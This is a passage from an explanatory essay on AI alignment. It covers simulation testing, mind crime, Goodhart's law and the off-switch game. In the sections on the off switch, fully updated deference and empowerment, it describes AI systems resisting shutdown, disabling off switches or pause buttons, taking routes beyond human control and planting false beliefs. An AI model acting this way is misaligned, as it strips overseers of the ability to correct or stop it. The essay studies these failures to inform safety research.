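The forecasts and ratings are the same in both rows, so a thief who copied the models, or a government that seized them, would only have to change the weights. Hibbard thinks AI is more likely to help a small group gain power over everyone else than to turn against humanity.

Several rival systems might limit one another's power, but competition between them would be dangerous. Hibbard points out that each system would also have a reason to watch everyone, including the people it does not serve. A single system would avoid the competition, but it would have absolute power. He calls the choice "a real dilemma" and does not resolve it.

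Hibbard would test a system in a simulated world before it acts in the real one. People would look at the results only after the simulation had ended, when the system could no longer gain anything by bribing them. He wants the results to be public, and he wants the law to treat the designers and managers of advanced AI as representatives of all humanity.

Such a test could reveal a badly chosen aim. But the simulated world relies on a learned model of people, and if the system learned from the same data, both might contain the same errors. The testers would also have access to the system they were supposed to restrain, and Hibbard admits they would be tempted to let it out for their own purposes.

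People could also check the models against their own knowledge of themselves, if anyone listened to them. Suppose Diego says that involving his family in his treatment would harm him, but his model predicts that it would help. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that his therapist may see his disagreement as a symptom the model predicted rather than a reason to correct the model. Governments might similarly consult a simulated public instead of the real one. Bonagiri and colleagues call for independent review and a way to dispute predictions, including those that influence people before anyone makes a formal decision. But an owner with models of the reviewers, judges and voters could work out in advance which complaints were safe to ignore.

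### Could the simulated people suffer?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *mind crime* for moral harm that takes place inside an AI's computations. Yudkowsky explains that an AI might contain trillions of suffering conscious beings without anyone intending it. *mindcrime introduction* compares modeling a person to modeling a plane, where a rough model needs only the plane's shape, mass and engine power, but one good enough for engineers has to simulate the air flowing over the wings. A very accurate model of a person might likewise have to reproduce much of what goes on in that person's mind.

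Hibbard's design could create such beings in enormous numbers. In its first version, simulated people rate futures they have lived through, and the machine has to examine bad futures to avoid them. If it sampled 10,000 futures for eight billion people, and 1% of the simulated lives involved severe suffering, there would be 800 billion such lives, or 100 for every real person.

In the amended version, simulated people from the present visit each future only briefly, so they avoid most of what happens there. But the machine still has to simulate the future world and its inhabitants for them to visit. Hibbard's average includes only the real people on his list, so the machine would have no direct reason to spare the simulated ones, or to keep them running once it had their ratings.

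In *Nonperson Predicates* (December 2008), Yudkowsky looked for a test that could rule out personhood. The test would have to flag every program that is a person but could also flag some that are not, so any program it cleared would be safe to run. This is easier than drawing an exact line, because wrongly flagging a program harms nobody. For example, a test could clear an insurer's table of death rates and flag anything more complicated. That would probably be safe, but it would flag every model that Hibbard's machine needs.

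A more useful test would need to identify which features of a program give rise to experience. According to *[SEQ RERUN] Nonperson Predicates*, a summary of the essay, this requires some progress on the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why physical processes come with experience. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article on an AI alignment website, adds that banning the obvious ways of modelling people might not work. The machine would look for the next most accurate method, which might contain a person in a form nobody had foreseen.

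One reply is that a machine can predict feelings without having them, just as a doctor can predict that a broken leg will hurt without feeling the pain. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and thought that a simulated mind would likewise not be a real one. Another philosopher, David Chalmers, argues that a program that reproduced a brain's organisation in enough detail would be conscious. Even if Chalmers is right, many forecasts don't need that much detail.

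Wellyanto and colleagues' chatbot gives this reply some support. People who knew the researcher chatted with the chatbot and with a friend who was imitating him, and in 7 of 10 games they mistook the chatbot for him. Ten games are too few to show that it imitated him better than his friends did. But it used a language model that looked up his old messages and had a description of his personality, without simulating his brain. However, each game lasted at most ten minutes, and predicting how he would feel after ten years in a war zone might require a much more detailed model.

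Asking a simulated person whether they are conscious would not show whether they are. An accurate simulation of Nora would say yes because the real Nora would. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed looking inside AI systems for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a global workspace, which makes information available to many parts of a system. They found no strong candidates for consciousness among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one.

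Theories of consciousness disagree about whether a simulation could be conscious. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical structure of a system, implies that a program on an ordinary computer would not be conscious however closely it copied a brain. Global workspace theory could count the same program as conscious. A designer who trusted the first theory would see no harm in simulating a billion miserable lives, while one who trusted the second might refuse to simulate any.

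Arbital suggests avoiding the problem by designing AIs that do not model human minds in great detail. Hibbard's machine could come closer to this by giving simulated people written descriptions of bad futures instead of worlds to explore. But it would still have to predict what life would be like in each future to write those descriptions, and a description might leave out what people would have objected to.

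## How should a system act on a model it knows to be imperfect?

Any welfare model will contain errors, and a system that picks the highest-scoring of many actions will tend to pick one that the model overrates. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure that normally correlates with something valuable becomes a worse guide to it once someone tries to raise the measure.

### Why a harder search magnifies errors

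Suppose a model scores many possible actions, and both the scores and the actions' true effects on welfare follow a bell curve. If the two correlate at r, an action that scores k standard deviations above average is really only r × k standard deviations above average, on average. About one action in 740 scores 3 standard deviations or more above average. The benefit of choosing an action at that level depends on the correlation:

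| Correlation between scores and true effects | Average true gain | Chance that the action is worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | Less than one in a billion |

The Columbia digital twins reached a correlation of about 0.20, but it was measured across people rather than actions, so the first row is only a rough guide to what such a model could achieve. A machine that took its scores literally would predict five times the gain it actually produced.

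A machine can make better choices by shrinking its less reliable scores more. Suppose a familiar treatment scores 2 and an untried one scores 3, but the correlation between score and actual gain is 0.9 for familiar treatments and 0.2 for untried ones. Multiplying each score by its correlation gives expected gains of 1.8 and 0.6, so the machine should choose the familiar treatment. This works only if the machine knows where its model is unreliable, which is hard to learn for actions nobody has tried.

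How much a model helps also depends on whether its errors follow a bell curve. Suppose a machine compares 1,000 futures. Its model is exactly right about 999 of them and overrates one, chosen at random, by 10 standard deviations. The correlation between scores and true welfare is still 0.95. The best future is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, but the machine will almost certainly choose the overrated one, which on average is no better than a future picked at random. The machine therefore gains nothing from this model, whereas the model with a correlation of 0.2 produced a gain of 0.6 standard deviations.

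*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version of this. It treats a system's score as true utility plus an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are much more common than under a bell curve, a system can reach arbitrarily high scores with almost no gain in true utility. This can happen even if training penalises the system for moving far from its original behaviour. If huge errors are rare enough and unrelated to true utility, optimising the score does raise true utility. Hibbard's machine would be very exposed to rare errors, because looking only ten steps ahead can produce 10^20 histories. An error that affects one history in a trillion would then affect 100 million.

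In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured over-optimisation in language models related to GPT-3. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they selected answers that the smaller models scored more and more highly, the large model's scores first rose and then fell. When they picked the best of many answers, the real gain roughly followed

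gain = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are constants. The gain peaks when d is α ÷ 2β and falls to zero when d is twice that. Larger reward models did better, but a designer who saw only the smaller model's scores would not have known when to stop.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied whether a strict enough accuracy test could rule out disaster. In one version of their model, a machine passes if its values differ noticeably from people's in only a tiny share of possible worlds. They prove that, however strict the test, some set of values can pass it and still lead to the worst possible world as the machine becomes more powerful. The proof starts with people's own values and adds a narrow spike that gives the worst world the top score. The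 theorem doesn't show that training would produce such values, and Cross and colleagues expect most natural sets of values that pass a strict test to be close to people's.

### What the objective leaves out

A welfare model may also leave out something that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers can easily measure only some of these, so they tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement. The paper represents limited resources by requiring that the squares of the four quantities add up to no more than 100.

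Suppose that none of the quantities can fall below 0, and that revenue and engagement start at 1 while diversity and well-being start at 7:

| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | What the system maximises | What the designers care about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system at first improves things for everyone, so anyone who stopped a test partway would judge it a success. But it keeps using up whatever it was not told to protect, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, if it settles on a final state, every omitted quantity ends at its minimum. The overall result is sure to be bad if each further gain in a measured quantity takes more resources and adds less benefit, and if an omitted quantity can fall low enough. A system that measured life satisfaction and left out freedom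 could likewise improve lives at first and then reduce freedom to its minimum.

Even with a complete list of what matters, the machine must also weigh the items correctly. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant system whose goals include both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it weighs the two incorrectly, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely to serve as many meals as possible.

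*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how a small reward for the wrong thing can have a large effect. Suppose a machine earns 100 each time it reaches a goal, which takes 50 steps, for an average of 2 per step. It needs money to reach the goal, and its designers mistakenly give it a reward of 5 for every step it holds the money. It then earns the most by keeping the money forever and never reaching the goal. A welfare model could make this mistake with income or health, which people value largely for what they make possible.

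Engineers can detect such problems by keeping some measures out of the training. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes treating alignment as a question of whether a system that does well on some proxies also does well on others it has not seen. For example, a system trained on life satisfaction could be checked against friendships, sleep and how often people change their minds about its advice. If satisfaction rises while the other measures get worse, something is wrong. But if engineers keep redesigning the system until the hidden measures look good too, those measures become targets and lose much of their value as a check.

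### The off switch

Russell's remedy is to keep the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to let them stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, models this idea as a game. A robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch the robot off.

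Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. A person who knows what is good for them will allow the action if it is worth +10 and switch the robot off otherwise, so waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. A robot designed to do what is best for the person therefore has no reason to disable its off switch.

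People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

At e = 0.4 this falls to 2, and the robot does just as well by acting at once. More generally, if the robot thinks its action is good with a probability p of more than one half, it gains by waiting only if e is less than 1 − p, meaning that the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. If p is 0.99, the robot gains nothing by consulting a person who is wrong 2% of the time.

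It is sometimes reasonable for a system not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a superintelligence might see all of us as toddlers, which would be dangerous if its confidence were mistaken. Designers can't solve this by making the machine doubt everything, because it would then be of little use. Excessive doubt also does more harm the more actions the machine has to choose from.

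*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, but all these versions require the robot's estimates to be sound. Carey (2017) examines unsound estimates in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, using an example in which a programming error reverses a sign in the robot's reward function in 10% of cases. In half of these, the robot ignores every instruction and causes a loss of 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, while the most anyone can gain is 2, so people would be better off without the robot. The error also makes the robot ignore the off switch, which is meant for this kind of failure.

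Carey then supposes that engineers force the robot to obey the switch whatever it believes. People can now get an average result of 0.9. But if the faulty robot has another route on which nobody can switch it off, it takes that route, and the average becomes negative again. Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown doesn't reliably help. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down even when it works properly. If the reward exactly offsets what the robot would lose by shutting down, it may still dismantle the switch to reuse the parts.

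A robot may also know things that the person doesn't. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the program for deleting them is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely:

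| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks the person first, she should say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If it runs old programs without asking and asks only about new ones, the average is 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking her, even though she makes no mistakes and they share the same goal. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. A superintelligence would have far more private information than this assistant.

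Asking also takes people's time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses how a penalty for sending a message changes the best strategy. In the example above, if asking lowers the payoff by 4, the robot gains nothing from waiting, even for a perfect judge.

### When the machine has learned all it can

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out a more basic objection from Yudkowsky. A robot that defers because it is uncertain could instead avoid being switched off, learn everything it can about what people want, and then act. In the example, it would study the person until it knew whether the action was worth +10 or −10. It would then expect 6 without relying on the person's judgment, which is better than the 6 − 10e it would expect from deferring. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues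 themselves mention that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

This would do harm only if the robot's method of learning led it to the wrong values. The robot would then stop deferring to people just when they most needed it to, because it would treat their protests as evidence it had already taken into account.

Russell and Yudkowsky discussed the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that a robot could become certain of a very bad goal only if its designers had given the right goal a probability of zero at the start. He added that continuing to observe people is itself an action, so if observing might do harm, for instance because the robot is blocking a railway line, the robot has a reason to ask about that too. And if the robot's final values were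 slightly wrong but gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, people would probably be far better off than without the robot.

Yudkowsky answered that a robot can stop deferring while it is still uncertain, once it concludes that further evidence isn't worth collecting. He thinks any learning rule people now know how to write down would lead the robot to values far from human ones. A perfect rule would produce a machine that did what people want, but not one that lets people correct a mistake in the rule.

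The two sides agree on some of the mathematics. In his 2022 essay, Russell accepts that a machine can average over uncertainty it cannot resolve and then act as if it had a definite goal, but he argues that this is wrong while more evidence is available. They disagree about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that no evidence would correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem makes this a real possibility, because all four accounts of why Tom smokes fit everything he could ever do or say. In using the 99.9% figure, Russell also assumes that the error has small effects, but Cross and colleagues show that values can closely match people's in almost every possible world and still lead to the worst one.

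The objection is weaker for machines that still have a lot to learn. People also keep changing, so there may always be something new to learn. Uncertainty could therefore keep a machine correctable during the years when people are finding its worst mistakes, but it can't replace a sound method of learning or an off switch that works whatever the machine believes.

### Choosing a good action instead of the best one

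Another approach is to search less hard for the highest-scoring action. In 2016, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer. It starts with a set of actions that its designers consider reasonably safe, such as those people typically take in the same situation, and picks at random from the best-scoring share, such as the top 10%.

In the earlier example of 1,000 futures, a machine that picks the future with the highest score gains nothing on average. One that picks at random from the top 100 has only a 1% chance of choosing the overrated future and gains about 1.7 standard deviations on average. When errors are harmless, however, picking at random from the top group gains less than picking the top scorer. With bell-curve errors and a correlation of 0.2, picking at random from the top 10% gains 0.35 standard deviations on average, while picking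 the highest-scoring of 1,000 futures gains 0.65.

Taylor also showed that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1 ÷ q times that of choosing at random from the original collection of actions, where q is the share it picks from. If one typical action in a million is disastrous, a quantilizer with q at 10% has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing a disastrous one each time it acts. It still needs a model good enough to rank actions, but it doesn't have to identify which high scores are mistakes.

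The guarantee depends on how safe the actions in the original collection are. A collection of typical human actions would include starting wars, and it would have no examples of many things a superintelligence could do. Small risks also accumulate. Over 100,000 independent decisions, each with a one in 100,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. And if only a very unusual action would cure a disease, a quantilizer would probably miss it.

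Designers could instead tell the system to leave everything outside its objective unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this prevents the losses in their model. But in the recommender example, a system that had to keep diversity and well-being at 7 couldn't improve anything, because it had no other resources to use. A system given this instruction would also need to recognise everything it must not affect, including things its designers never thought to mention.

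### Protecting people's power to choose

A machine might help people without learning what they want by making them better able to get whatever they want. Russell expects machines in assistance games to do this even if they know nothing about people's preferences. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, make it the machine's main objective. In the version they tested, one person's power is

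W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

V(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g by trying, and the sum runs over all the goals the person might have. Someone who can reliably reach either of two goals has a power of log₂(1 + 1) = 1, equivalent to one yes-or-no choice. Someone who has a 50% chance of reaching whichever of four goals they try for has a power of log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0. Squaring the probabilities therefore favours options people can rely on.

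To combine different people's power, the machine adds up −2^(−W) for each person, where W is that person's power. Two people, each with a power of 1, score −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. If the machine takes away one person's last choice, lowering their power to 0, and raises the other's power to 10, the total is about −1 − 0.001 = −1.001, which is worse. No gain for the second person, however large, could make up for the first person's loss.

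Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from a green square. The robot didn't know that the person wanted to reach the square. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way.

This avoids the problem of inferring Tom's true preferences, but the machine still needs a good model of the world and of what each person can do. It also has to judge how well people choose, because too many options can overwhelm them. Under Heitzig and Potham's approximation, it would offer about 19 options to someone who chooses fairly reliably (a β of 3) and only about two to someone less reliable (a β of 1). If it underestimated people's judgment, it would restrict their options while trying to empower them.

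Heitzig and Potham describe several other possible failures. The machine might give people false beliefs about one another if this made them cooperate better. It might gain more power than the people it was helping, for instance through discoveries only it could understand. If it estimated that it was very helpful, it might disable its own pause button. To reduce such risks, Heitzig and Potham have the machine favour high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one, and they call for independent testing.

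Power also isn't the same as welfare. A grieving widower may have as many options as he did before his wife died and still be worse off. A machine that made everyone more powerful would also help people who want to hurt others, and whether it protected their victims would depend on how it weighed the victims' loss of power.

### Following the norms of a role

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles instead of trying to satisfy preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. We already rely on each other to follow such standards. A doctor can advise Tom to stop smoking, offer him treatment and accept his refusal without deciding what he really wants. A shopkeeper can likewise sell him cigarettes but refuse to sell them to his ten-year-old son.

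A machine that followed such norms would need much less information about each person, but it would still have to recognise when a norm applies and when there is an exception. For example, a doctor must keep a patient's secrets unless the patient plans to kill someone. The machine would also have to predict the results of its actions well enough to know whether it was being careless.

Heitzig and Potham expect their machine to follow many norms without being told to, because people make their plans assuming that others will follow those norms. If everyone expects traffic to keep to the right, a machine that drove on the left would make it harder for people to get where they are going.

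Norms can be unjust, however, as those of 1900 were to women who wanted careers. Norms also depend on those who follow them having roughly human abilities. We let salespeople try to persuade customers as long as they don't lie, but a superintelligence might be able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything without lying. And we have no norms for an adviser who knows everyone and can forecast the effects of every law. People would have to work them out before they had any experience of such an adviser.

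### Asking people and leaving choices to them

The machine could also tell people what it expects to happen and let them decide. The forecast would still have to be good enough to be useful, but the machine wouldn't need to know how much someone values a career compared with living near their parents. Heitzig and Potham's machine would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out a command. In one of their minimal examples, where people give the wrong command 10% of the time, it asks twice before obeying.

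Several people can make better decisions than one. In the off-switch example, waiting is worth 3 if the judge is wrong 30% of the time. If 11 such judges vote and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 8% of the time, and waiting is worth 5.2. But if all 11 get their information from the same machine, their errors won't be independent, and the vote may be no better than a single judge's opinion.

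Institutions such as courts, elections and a free press add ways to discover and reverse mistakes. In the recommender example, the designers could change the objective when all four quantities reached 5, before the system began to do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular corrections of this kind can guarantee improvement, provided that the system doesn't waste resources, people know which things matter most at each point, and the system doesn't change the world faster than they can react.

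A superintelligence could easily break the last condition. If it made a million decisions a day and people could review only a thousand, it would have to choose which ones to show them, and to choose well it would need a model of what they care about. It would also choose how to describe the options. People in the advice trial mostly followed a chatbot's recommendations, which did not improve their well-being, so a person's agreement may show only that the machine was convincing.

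People may also stop wanting to decide. Russell warns of a future like the one in E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people become helpless because machines manage everything. The machines might recognise the danger and stand back so that people had to make an effort. But Russell fears that people would tire of the effort and design machines that help a little more than they should.
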